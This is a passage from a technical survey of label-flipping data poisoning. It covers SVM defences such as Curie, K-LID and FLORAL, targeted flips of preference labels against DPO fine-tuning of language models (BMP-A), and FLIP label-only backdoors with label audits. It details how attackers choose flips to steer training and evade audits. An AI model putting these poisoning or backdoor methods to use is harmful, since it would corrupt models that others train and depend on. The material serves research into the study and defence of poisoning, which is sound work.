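The simplest defence is to lower C. This lowers the cap on every dual coefficient, so a single false label has less influence and more points help set the boundary. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes signs that this makes SVMs more robust to mislabelled data. In the earlier example of five similar points, the SVM ignored one flipped label as long as C stayed below about 3.8.

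Lowering C can backfire when the attacker flips many labels in one place. In the 100-point example, with 25 points at each of −3, −1, 1 and 3 and a linear kernel, suppose the attacker flips 11 labels at 3. The boundary stays at 0 with C = 1 but moves to 0.67 with C = 0.1, for a test error of 8.3%. The lower cap also limits the correctly labelled points at 1, which have to offset the flipped ones. They would need a total weight of 2.7 to hold the boundary in place, but the cap allows them only 2.5.

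The kernel correction that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov proposed in 2011 spreads the weight in another way. It assumes that each label flips independently with probability μ. On average, the product of two different points' labels then shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2μ)², which is 0.49 when μ = 0.15. The product of a point's label with itself is always 1. The correction therefore multiplies every kernel value between different points by (1 − 2μ)² and leaves the diagonal of the kernel matrix unchanged. In the dual problem, the correction acts as a penalty on the squares of the coefficients, so training favours many moderate coefficients over a few large ones.

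Attackers don't flip labels independently, and chosen flips badly damaged the corrected SVM in the 2012 experiments. The correction may not even help against random flips. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* tested it with μ = 0.15 on six datasets, averaging the error over flip rates from 0 to 30%. Under random flips, the corrected SVM did worse than the plain SVM on all six. On handwritten digits, its average error was 5.2%, compared with 0.6% for the plain SVM. Using the same μ at every flip rate may explain part of the difference.

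### Looking for false labels

Paudice and colleagues relabel suspicious points before training. For each training point, their method finds its k nearest neighbours and the most common label among them. If the share of neighbours with that label reaches a threshold between 0.5 and 1, the point gets that label.

When the greedy attack from the same paper flipped 20% of the labels, the method kept a linear classifier's error close to its clean level on the breast-cancer and spam data and only slightly above it on handwritten 1s and 7s. On clean data the method raised the error a little, because it also changes some correct labels where the classes overlap. Choosing k required a small validation set that the attacker could not alter. Larger values of k worked better under heavy poisoning, and smaller ones when there was little or none.

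Relabelling assumes that correct labels outnumber false ones around each flipped point. In the earlier example with groups of nine nearly identical points, suppose the attacker flips six labels in a group and the defender checks each point's eight nearest neighbours. Each of the three remaining correct points has six neighbours with false labels, so relabelling flips those three too, and all nine labels end up false. Paudice and colleagues leave coordinated attack points to future research.

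Curie deletes suspicious points instead of relabelling them. Laishram and Phoha (2016), in *Curie*, describe a filter with three steps:

1. Group the training points into clusters by their features alone.
2. Add the label as an extra feature with a large weight, and measure each point's average squared distance from other points in its cluster.
3. Drop every point whose distance is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

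The filter was tested on 2,500 images of handwritten 0s and 1s, with poisoned points added. With 5% poison, a linear SVM had an accuracy of 85.1% without the filter and 99.0% with it. The added points were specially crafted, so the test is weaker evidence of how well the filter handles flips of existing labels.

The fixed threshold also limits how much poison the filter can handle. If a share p of the labels in every cluster is false and the label dominates the distance, each false label lies √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean. This gap falls from 4.4 standard deviations at 5% to 1.7 at 25% and 1.5 at 30%, so beyond about 27% the filter would keep every false label. At any budget, it would also miss a cluster in which all the labels are false.

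Laishram and Phoha pointed out that an attacker would need points that both pass the filter and harm the classifier, and they knew of no such attack. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) later presented such attacks, but its strong attacks require the attacker to control the features.

A softer option is to keep suspicious points but give them less weight. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* does this with K-LID, a kernel version of local intrinsic dimensionality. This quantity measures how quickly a point gains neighbours as the radius around it grows. If r₁, …, r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours and r_max is the largest of them, the estimate is

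LID = −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ / r_max)).

Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7. Neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give 8.5, because the point sits apart from all of them. A flipped point tends to be far from the points that share its new label and close to those that don't. The defence therefore divides the estimate based on points with the same label by the estimate based on points with the other label. A point with a high ratio is suspicious and gets a weight β as low as 0.1, which lowers the cap on its dual coefficient from C to βC.

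This weighting lowered the average error of an RBF SVM in all 30 combinations of six datasets and five attacks. Under alfa-tilt on handwritten digits, the error fell from 17.1% to 6.6%. The gains were often smaller, and a least-squares SVM, which gives every training point some weight, sometimes did much better. On simulated radio data under alfa-tilt, the average error was 42.8% for the plain SVM, 37.7% with K-LID weights and 22.8% for the least-squares SVM. (That paper abbreviates the least-squares SVM to LS-SVM, a name that Bal and colleagues use for relabelling.)

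To set the weights, the defender needs to know how the ratio is distributed among clean points and among flipped ones. In the experiments, the defender had both distributions, but in practice a defender would have to estimate them by simulating an attack or asking an expert to check a sample. At a flip rate of 30% the two distributions overlapped so much that most points got the same low weight, probably because flipped points had other flipped points as neighbours.

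### How FLORAL works

The defences so far process a fixed set of labels. FLORAL changes some labels in every round of training, so that the SVM learns not to depend on them. Each round has four steps:

1. A simulated attacker flips L labels, drawn at random from the 2L points with the highest dual coefficients.
2. The SVM takes the gradient step described earlier, now on the altered labels. Each αᵢ changes by η(1 − y′ᵢ g(xᵢ)), where y′ᵢ is the altered label, g(xᵢ) the score without the bias and η the step size.
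3. A projection restores the SVM's constraints. It subtracts s·y′ᵢ from each coefficient and cuts the result off at 0 and C, with the shift s chosen so that the two classes have equal total weight.
4. The original labels return, and the next round starts from the new coefficients.

For example, suppose two positive points have coefficients of 0.6 and 0.2 after the gradient step, and one negative point has 0.4. The projection subtracts about 0.13 from each positive point's coefficient and adds the same amount to the negative point's. This gives about 0.47, 0.07 and 0.53, so each class totals about 0.53. Bal and colleagues ran 500 rounds on the Moon dataset and 1,000 on the IMDB film reviews.

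They describe the process as a Stackelberg game, in which the SVM, as leader, first reveals its coefficients and the attacker, as follower, then chooses which labels to flip. At an equilibrium, another round changes nothing because the attacker's best flips against the SVM are the ones it was trained on.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Under the main theorem, the coefficients stay close to an equilibrium and converge to it if training starts close enough and the step size is small enough. The theorem also assumes no ties at the top of the ranking and no random draw. Under these assumptions, the attacker flips the same labels in every round near the equilibrium, so the SVM trains on a fixed dataset.

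The printed proof has a repairable gap. It relies on small gradient steps always shrinking the distance from the equilibrium, measured as the largest difference in any one coefficient. With an RBF kernel, that argument works only if each point's similarities to all the other points add up to less than 1, and on dense data such as Moon they add up to far more. The theorem still holds when no two training points are identical, because the Euclidean distance then shrinks with a small enough step.

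Bal and colleagues also prove convergence from any starting point under a stricter condition, which their experiments could not have met. For the Moon dataset, the condition requires more than 28,000 points with coefficients strictly between 0 and C, even with the smallest L they used (5) and the largest step size (0.0007), but the training set has only 500 points.

Neither result concerns accuracy. The four-point example with L = 1 has only two equilibria, and in each the attacker flips one of the two inner labels. The boundary then lies at 2 or −2 and the test error is 25%, while a plain SVM trained on the clean labels makes no errors. (Both equilibria involve a tie, so the theorem would not cover them.) Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether FLORAL helps on real data.

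### Results against other defences

With 25% of the labels flipped, FLORAL ended training with higher accuracy than a plain SVM in every test that Bal and colleagues report for their main settings:

| Data and attack | FLORAL | Plain SVM | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, distant flips | 76.8% | 71.7% | 72.1% (relabelling) |
| Moon, alfa | 76.3% | 75.0% | 74.1% (Curie) |
| Moon, alfa-tilt | 82.4% | 72.2% | 79.1% (relabelling) |
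| Moon, greedy attack | 90.3% | 82.2% | 90.6% (relabelling) |
| Digits 1 and 7, top-k rule | 83.0% | 74.1% | 82.2% (Curie) |
| Digits 1 and 7, alfa-tilt | 78.8% | 71.3% | 75.4% (neural network trained on perturbed inputs) |

FLORAL beat the plain SVM by 9.4 points on Moon with 15% or 20% distant flips. On clean Moon data it was almost as accurate as the plain SVM, at 96.6% against 96.8%.

FLORAL compares less well with other defences at smaller budgets. With 10% of the labels flipped on Moon, at least one other defence matched or beat it under all four attacks. Two of these margins were only 0.1 or 0.2 points, but under alfa, relabelling reached 95.4% and FLORAL 90.2%. With 5% of the labels flipped by the greedy attack, the plain SVM beat FLORAL by 96.7% to 95.4%. The kernel matters too. With a much narrower kernel and 25% distant flips, Curie beat FLORAL by 74.4% to 72.0%.

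Bal and colleagues answer that FLORAL is the more general defence, because relabelling was designed for the greedy attack and does badly on clean data. The second-best method did vary from test to test, and a defender can't know in advance which attack to expect. But the clean-data figure for relabelling looks odd, because it is 88.1% with the main kernel width (γ = 1), yet 95.2% with a wider kernel and 96.4% with a narrower one. Relabelling takes place before training and doesn't use the SVM's kernel, so some other setting probably caused the low figure.

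On the film reviews, the differences in accuracy are tiny. Bal and colleagues used FLORAL to classify features from RoBERTa. With 40% of the labels flipped, FLORAL had 86.36% accuracy and the next best SVM variant, which used K-LID weights, had 85.94%, a difference of about 105 of the 25,000 test reviews. With 10% flipped, FLORAL and the plain SVM had the same accuracy.

FLORAL's lead over RoBERTa itself was much larger, at 9.2 points, but a plain SVM on the same features also beat RoBERTa by 8.7 points. The features seem to come from a model fine-tuned on clean labels. If so, they contain information that a defender with poisoned labels would not have.

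### How fair the comparison is

The paper's tables give two accuracies for each method, the final one and a "best" one, which is the highest test accuracy at any point during training. The final accuracy is the fairer measure, since stopping at the peak requires correctly labelled data. With 15% distant flips on Moon, FLORAL led the plain SVM by 9.4 points at the end of training but by only 3.2 points when each method was at its peak, so much of its advantage there was protection against training for too long.

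With 25% of the digit labels flipped by the top-k rule, the plain SVM's accuracy never rose above 74.1%, while FLORAL's peaked at 85.3%. Curie's peaked at 88.7% before falling to 82.2%.

On Moon, Bal and colleagues tried five values of L for FLORAL and reported the best one. Smaller values worked better on clean data and larger ones on heavily poisoned data. The team also set the kernel correction, Curie and relabelling to match the true share of poisoned labels. A defender who doesn't know this share would have to guess the settings for all of these methods, so the results may overstate how well they work.

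Each accuracy is an average of only five runs. With distant flips on Moon, FLORAL's final accuracy was higher at a 15% budget (91.7%) than at 10% (90.7%), so differences of about one percentage point are weak evidence of a real effect.

### Poisoned labels that FLORAL flips back

When the training labels are already poisoned, some of FLORAL's flips restore correct labels, probably because poisoned points tend to have high dual coefficients. Bal and colleagues report that these flips recovered 25–35% of the poisoned labels on the Moon dataset.

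Recovering a third of the false labels doesn't necessarily leave fewer of them, because the attacker's other flips make correct labels false. If P labels are false and r of the L flips hit them, the number of false labels in that round is

P + L − 2r.

Suppose 25 of the 500 Moon labels are false, L is also 25, and the recovery rate is 30%. The number of false labels then rises to 35. If 125 labels are false and L is 50, the same recovery rate reduces the number to 100. The number falls only when more than half of the flipped labels were false.

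Chance alone can also produce a high recovery rate. At the largest setting, L = 125, an attacker who flipped a random quarter of the labels would recover 25% of the poisoned ones on average.

FLORAL's constant label changes probably also help by stopping badly fitted labels from building up as much weight as they otherwise would. Suppose the SVM fits a poisoned point badly, with y·g(x) = −2 under its false label. In ordinary training, the point's coefficient grows by 3η per round. If the point is always in FLORAL's pool, its label is reversed in half the rounds, and the coefficient shrinks by η in those rounds, so it grows by only η on average. The coefficient of a point with y·g(x) = 0.5 also grows by η on average if the point is always in the pool. Leaving the projection aside, FLORAL therefore evens out the coefficients of the highest-ranked points. The kernel correction has a similar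 effect, but FLORAL's is concentrated on the points with the most weight.

### Attackers who know the defence

In all of these FLORAL experiments, the poisoned labels were set before the defence started. The digit test with the top-k rule used the same kind of attack that FLORAL simulates during training. The tests with alfa, alfa-tilt and the greedy attack were a useful check on whether FLORAL works against other attacks, but none of these attacks is tailored to FLORAL. Bal and colleagues acknowledge that defences of this kind do not adapt and so may not work against every label attack, and that FLORAL's effectiveness may vary.

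An attacker who knew about FLORAL could run it on a copy of the data and keep the flips that do the most damage after FLORAL has finished. A simpler approach would be to flip most of the labels in one region. Once the SVM fits the false labels there, many of those points become reserve vectors with coefficients near zero, so FLORAL's simulated attacker does not flip them. The SVM now fits the few correct labels left in the region badly, so those points get high coefficients and FLORAL flips their labels.

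The same approach would work against relabelling, Curie and K-LID weights, since all three depend on comparing a label with the labels around it. It doesn't require an unusual attack, because the flips in Zhao and colleagues' experiments already formed clusters. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* suggests building K-LID into an attack to see how much less damage an attacker can do while staying hidden.

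A small budget limits this attack, because the attacker can only take over regions with few training points. In a region where most labels are false, a defender needs outside information, such as a sample of hand-checked labels. Paudice and colleagues consider a small trusted dataset realistic for many applications, since people can check a fraction of the data before deploying a system. But the sample has to include points from the affected region, which a small random sample could easily miss.

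## Influential labels in neural networks and preference data

A trained neural network has no dual coefficients, so an attacker cannot use them to find the most influential labels. Influence functions can still estimate a label's effect, and there are two ways to connect a network to a kernel machine, which has a coefficient for every label.

### From networks to kernels

A very wide network trained with the hinge loss behaves like an SVM with the neural tangent kernel, and the network certificates described earlier rely on this. It does so because each parameter barely changes during training, so the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters stay almost constant. The network then acts as a linear model with those gradients as features, and every training example has a dual coefficient.

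In a network of ordinary width, the gradients change during training, and the labels affect how they change. A false label can therefore alter the kernel as well as the classifier built on it, unlike in an ordinary SVM, where the kernel is fixed in advance.

The other connection uses the network's last layer, which is usually a linear classifier applied to the outputs of the layer below. One can freeze the lower layers, treat their outputs as features and train a kernel SVM on them. This works at any network width, but the SVM's coefficients only show how labels affect the classifier on top, not whether false labels have already distorted the features.

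### RoBERTa on film reviews

Bal and colleagues tried both a whole network and an SVM on its features. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for three passes over 20,000 IMDB film reviews, using labels that they had poisoned with the gradient-based attack described earlier. They also trained a plain RBF SVM on 768 features per review from RoBERTa's last layer. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test reviews:

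| Labels flipped | RoBERTa, end of training | RoBERTa, peak | SVM on RoBERTa features, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.1% | 91.2% | 91.1% |
| 10% | 90.3% | 90.5% | 90.4% |
| 25% | 86.1% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| 30% | 83.6% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| 35% | 80.5% | 82.7% | 86.6% |
| 40% | 77.2% | 77.9% | 85.8% |

RoBERTa's accuracy falls slowly at first, as the SVMs' accuracy did on digits and half-moons. It loses 0.08 points for each 1% of labels flipped up to a 10% budget, and about 0.7 points per 1% between 35% and 40%. The slow start may be partly because the gradient ranking wastes flips on reviews that the clean model already gets wrong. The clean model misclassified about 9% of the test reviews. If its error on the training reviews was similar, misclassified training reviews could account for most of the 2,000 flips in the 10% budget, although training error is usually lower.

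With 40% of the labels poisoned, the SVM looks far more robust than RoBERTa, but the comparison is probably unfair because the SVM's features seem to come from a model fine-tuned on clean labels. Bal and colleagues never state this, but in their appendix they describe fine-tuning RoBERTa and extracting features before they describe the poisoned labels, and they mention no separate features for each budget. The results also suggest it, because if RoBERTa had learned the features from labels that were 40% false, an SVM trained on the same labels would probably have repeated many of RoBERTa's mistakes.

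If the features did come from clean labels, the experiment still separates damage to the classifier from damage to the features. False labels caused a drop of 5.3 points when they could affect only the classifier on top, and 13.9 points when they could affect the whole network. More than half of the damage to RoBERTa may therefore have come through its features. A fairer test of the SVM would use features from RoBERTa before any fine-tuning, or from RoBERTa fine-tuned on the same poisoned labels.

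Bal and colleagues also compared the top 25% of training reviews by dual coefficient in FLORAL's SVM with the top 25% by size of input gradient in RoBERTa. On clean data the two sets were almost the same, and the overlap shrank as the share of false labels grew. This makes sense, since both rankings favour examples that the model fits badly.

### Labels that compare two answers

Developers often fine-tune language models on human preferences. An annotator sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, so a label flip swaps the preferred answer with the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on these comparisons without first building a separate model of what people like.

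Yang, Xu and Lai (2026; a different team from Yang, Xu and Yu, who studied relabelling) analysed label flips against DPO in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. They assume a log-linear policy, in which the model represents each answer by a fixed list of features ψ and gives it a probability proportional to exp(θ·ψ), where θ is the vector of parameters to be learned. This is the last-layer approach again, since training never changes the features.

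For one comparison, let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. The DPO loss is

−log σ(z), with z = β(θ·v − b).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the model agrees with the label. The constant b comes from a reference model, usually the model before preference training, and β controls how closely the trained model has to follow the reference model. With fixed features, DPO is logistic regression on the differences v.

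The gradient of the loss is −β(1 − σ(z))v under the true label and βσ(z)v under the false one. Subtracting one from the other leaves

βv,

which does not depend on θ, just as in the logistic regression discussed earlier. The attacker can therefore compute the shift for every comparison before training starts.

### Choosing flips as a subset problem

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular parameters θ†. Training ends where the gradient of the total loss is zero. Let g† be the gradient at θ† with the correct labels. The attacker then needs a set of flips F whose shifts cancel it:

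Σᵢ∈F βvᵢ = −g†.

This removes the main difficulty of the SVM attacks, in which the attacker had to retrain the model to learn what a set of flips would do. An attacker who has already chosen the end point θ† can check any set of flips by adding vectors. If the sum misses its target by at most ε, the trained parameters are within ε/m of θ†, where m is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss. Yang and colleagues include a penalty on the parameters, which keeps m above zero.

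Finding the right flips is still hard because the attacker can use each shift at most once, and deciding whether any selection hits the target is NP-hard in general. For example, if three flips shift the gradient by 8, 6 and 5 in the same direction and the target is 11, only flipping the second and third reaches it exactly. An attacker who starts with the largest shift will miss the target.

The size of the target gives a lower bound on the number of flips. Yang and colleagues assume that no answer's feature vector is longer than 1, so v is at most 2 long and a single flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. An exact attack therefore needs at least

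‖g†‖ / (2β)

flips, or (‖g†‖ − ε)/(2β) if the attacker tolerates a miss of ε. With ‖g†‖ = 10 and β = 0.1, that is 50 flips.

Yang and colleagues observe that a smaller β makes each flip weaker, so cancelling a fixed g† may take more flips. But g† also changes with β. The part of g† that comes from the comparisons is multiplied by β, so β cancels out of the bound except in the part that comes from the penalty. Halving β therefore won't necessarily halve an attacker's power.

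The bound is low because it assumes that every flip has the largest possible shift and that all the shifts point the same way. A stricter condition takes their directions into account. Let B be the length of the longest shift and μ the largest absolute cosine between any two shifts. K flips can then move the gradient by at most

B √(K + μK(K − 1)).

With B = 1, K = 100 and μ = 0.1, the limit is 33, compared with 100 if all the shifts were parallel. If g† is longer than this limit by more than ε, no choice of K flips can succeed, so the defender has a certificate against that target. But μ is a maximum over all pairs, so two nearly identical comparisons anywhere in the dataset push it close to 1 and make the stricter condition almost useless.

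Yang and colleagues propose two search methods. One uses lattice reduction, which finds short combinations of vectors with whole-number coefficients, and is practical only for small datasets. The other, BMP-A, is a greedy method that at each step picks the flip whose direction is most closely aligned with the remaining target and subtracts that flip's shift from that target. In a test with 50 real comparisons, the researchers built the target from seven known flips, and both methods found all seven. The lattice method took 0.69 seconds and BMP-A about 0.0001 seconds. The test shows that the methods can recover an attack known to exist, but not how many flips an attacker would need for a target of their own.

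The printed version of BMP-A can also select a flip that points away from the target, because it picks the largest alignment in absolute value. A flip's direction is fixed, so adding that flip moves the result further from the target. BMP-A may therefore do less damage than a corrected version would.

### Chosen and random flips at the same budget

In a follow-up about defences, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) used three different methods to flip 48,000 of 160,000 comparisons (30%) from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. A frozen text model turned each answer into 384 features. The researchers measured damage by the KL divergence between the poisoned policy and one trained on correct labels, which is zero when both give the same probabilities to 100 candidate answers and grows as those probabilities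 differ.

| Flips chosen by | Divergence of undefended DPO |
|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.041 |
| Largest shift βv | 0.155 |
| BMP-A, aiming at a target | 0.289 |

BMP-A's target was the mirror image of the clean solution, equally far from the reference model but in the opposite direction. The attack caused seven times as much KL divergence as random label flips. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so the policy probably moved between two and three times as far.

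Random flips do only mild damage, partly because they weaken the preferences without reversing them. With 30% of labels flipped, 70% are still correct, and the false labels cancel some of the true ones equally in every direction. Flips also have no effect on comparisons in which both answers have identical features. The dataset contains 35,256 of these, 22% of the total, and about 10,600 of the random flips would have fallen on them. The text model reads only the first 256 tokens (word pieces) of the prompt and answer together, so long prompts probably left no room for the answers.

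The BMP-A attack did not depend on large shifts. Only 42% of its flips were among the 48,000 comparisons with the largest shifts, while a random choice among comparisons with any shift would have given 38%. The direction of the flips evidently mattered more than their size, because large shifts in different directions partly cancel. The strongest SVM attacks also relied on flips that reinforce each other.

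The result matters for defence too. Yang and colleagues propose removing the K comparisons with the largest shifts before training, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. A flip reverses v without changing its length, so the defender can compute this ranking from poisoned labels. They also tested a penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model, and an existing correction for random label noise. The table shows the divergence for each:

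| Training method | No flips | Random | Largest shifts | BMP-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Random-noise correction | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Removal | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Removal and penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Removal works very well when the attacker has flipped the same comparisons that removal deletes, but it slightly increases the damage from the BMP-A attack. Against BMP-A, it deletes 20,232 false labels and 27,768 correct ones. This lowers the share of false labels from 30% to 25%, but the model also loses many of the comparisons that counteracted the attack. The random-noise correction is the best method against random flips but by far the worst against BMP-A.

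The penalty limits the damage from BMP-A, but even with correct labels it moves the policy away from the standard solution, by a KL divergence of 0.069. It is robust partly because it makes the policy learn less from all labels, correct or incorrect. KL divergence doesn't measure whether the answers got better or worse, so it can't be used to judge whether the added robustness is worth the reduced learning.

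BMP-A also did damage at smaller budgets, causing divergences of 0.015, 0.035, 0.076 and 0.110 at budgets of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% on 6,000 comparisons from the same source. These figures are based on only two answers per prompt, so they are not on the same scale as those in the tables. The damage is roughly proportional to the budget, without the slow start of the SVM curves. The pattern was similar on two other preference datasets.

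All of these policies are log-linear, with only a few hundred adjustable parameters. In a full language model, the shift caused by flipping a label depends on the current parameters, so it changes during training. An attacker could still estimate the shift, but the subset problem and the lower bound would no longer be exact.

### Backdoors planted through labels alone

An attacker who wants to change a full network's training can try to match a whole sequence of parameter updates. FLIP, an attack by Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), uses this idea to plant a backdoor without touching any images. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* describes it in three steps:

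1. The attacker trains networks on a copy of the data with an ordinary backdoor, in which some images contain a trigger and have the attacker's label. They record how the parameters change during training.
2. They then search for soft labels on the clean images, with a value for every class, that make a new network's parameters follow the same path.
3. They flip the labels for which the soft labels favour a wrong class most strongly over the true one.

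The trigger never appears in the victim's training images, but the network learns to respond to it. The paper reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10. With 1,500 labels flipped, 3% of the total, a network classified 99.7% of trucks as deer when the trigger, a faint wave pattern, was added to the images. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 92.6% to 89.5%. With a small patch in one corner as the trigger, the attack worked on only 32.4% of images. The original paper had reported 99.9%, but with patches in all four corners.

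### Auditing the labels

An auditor in this setting has the images and their labels, but no trusted subset and no sign of an attack. The auditor gives each label a suspicion score, deletes the highest-scoring examples and trains the network on the rest.

The choice of features matters more than the choice of score. One simple score is the share of an image's 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. The paper tested this score on an attack that makes the network classify dogs as cats, and measured how often a flipped label scored higher than a correct one. This happened 55% of the time with features from the poisoned network, barely better than chance. It happened 97% of the time with features from DINOv2, a public image model that was not trained on these labels, and 99.5% of the time with features from the same type of network trained on correct labels.

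The poisoned network does badly because training has moved the mislabelled images close to others with the same false label. The result for clean-label features is another reason to doubt the IMDB comparison.

Searching for labels with a high training loss, which is roughly the network's equivalent of a high dual coefficient, works somewhat better than searching the poisoned features. But finding 90% of the flips in the dog-to-cat attack this way would require deleting 29,393 correctly labelled images. With DINOv2 features and a score that compares each image with the average of each class, the number falls to 2,082.

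The paper then retrained the network after each audit. SPECTRE, the defence that FLIP's authors recommend, searches the poisoned network's features and deletes 20% of every class. The table compares it with the class-average audit:

| Attack | Audit | Images deleted | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 99.7% | 89.5% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 1.0% | 90.9% |
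| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 0.2% | 92.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 94.7% | 89.3% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 51.3% | 89.1% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 24.3% | 91.9% |

Even a network trained on correct labels classifies 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats, so the backdoor's remaining success rate is somewhat lower than 24.3%.

An audit can score better at detecting flipped labels and still leave the network less safe. On the dog-to-cat attack, an audit called Confident Learning ranked flipped labels above correct ones 95.9% of the time, compared with 95.1% for an audit using class averages. But when both audits deleted the same number of images, the backdoor worked 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after class averages. The detection score covers the whole ranking, while the auditor deletes only the images at the top. Auditors, like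 attackers, need to retrain the model to measure the effect of the labels they choose.

An attacker who knows the audit can choose flips that pass it. When dog-to-cat flips were chosen to evade the class-average audit, that audit found only 1.4% of them, while the neighbour score found 58.5%. In a separate test where both audits deleted 5% of the data, switching to the score that the attacker had not targeted gave no clear benefit. However, evasion weakened the backdoor. Its success rate fell from 94.7% to between 14% and 24% after these audits, and the audits themselves caused only four or five points of that drop.

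How much an attack weakens when it has to evade detection depends on how similar the classes are. The paper counted the images that an attacker could relabel without the new label conflicting with those of most neighbouring images, and found 265 dogs for the label "cat" but no trucks for the label "deer". When every flipped label had to meet this condition, the success of the truck-to-deer attack fell from 99.9% to 0.2%. Truck to deer was the only pair tested with a count of zero, so the count has not yet been shown to predict where an audit will work. Calculating it also requires correct labels, so an auditor could only estimate it from the labels under suspicion.
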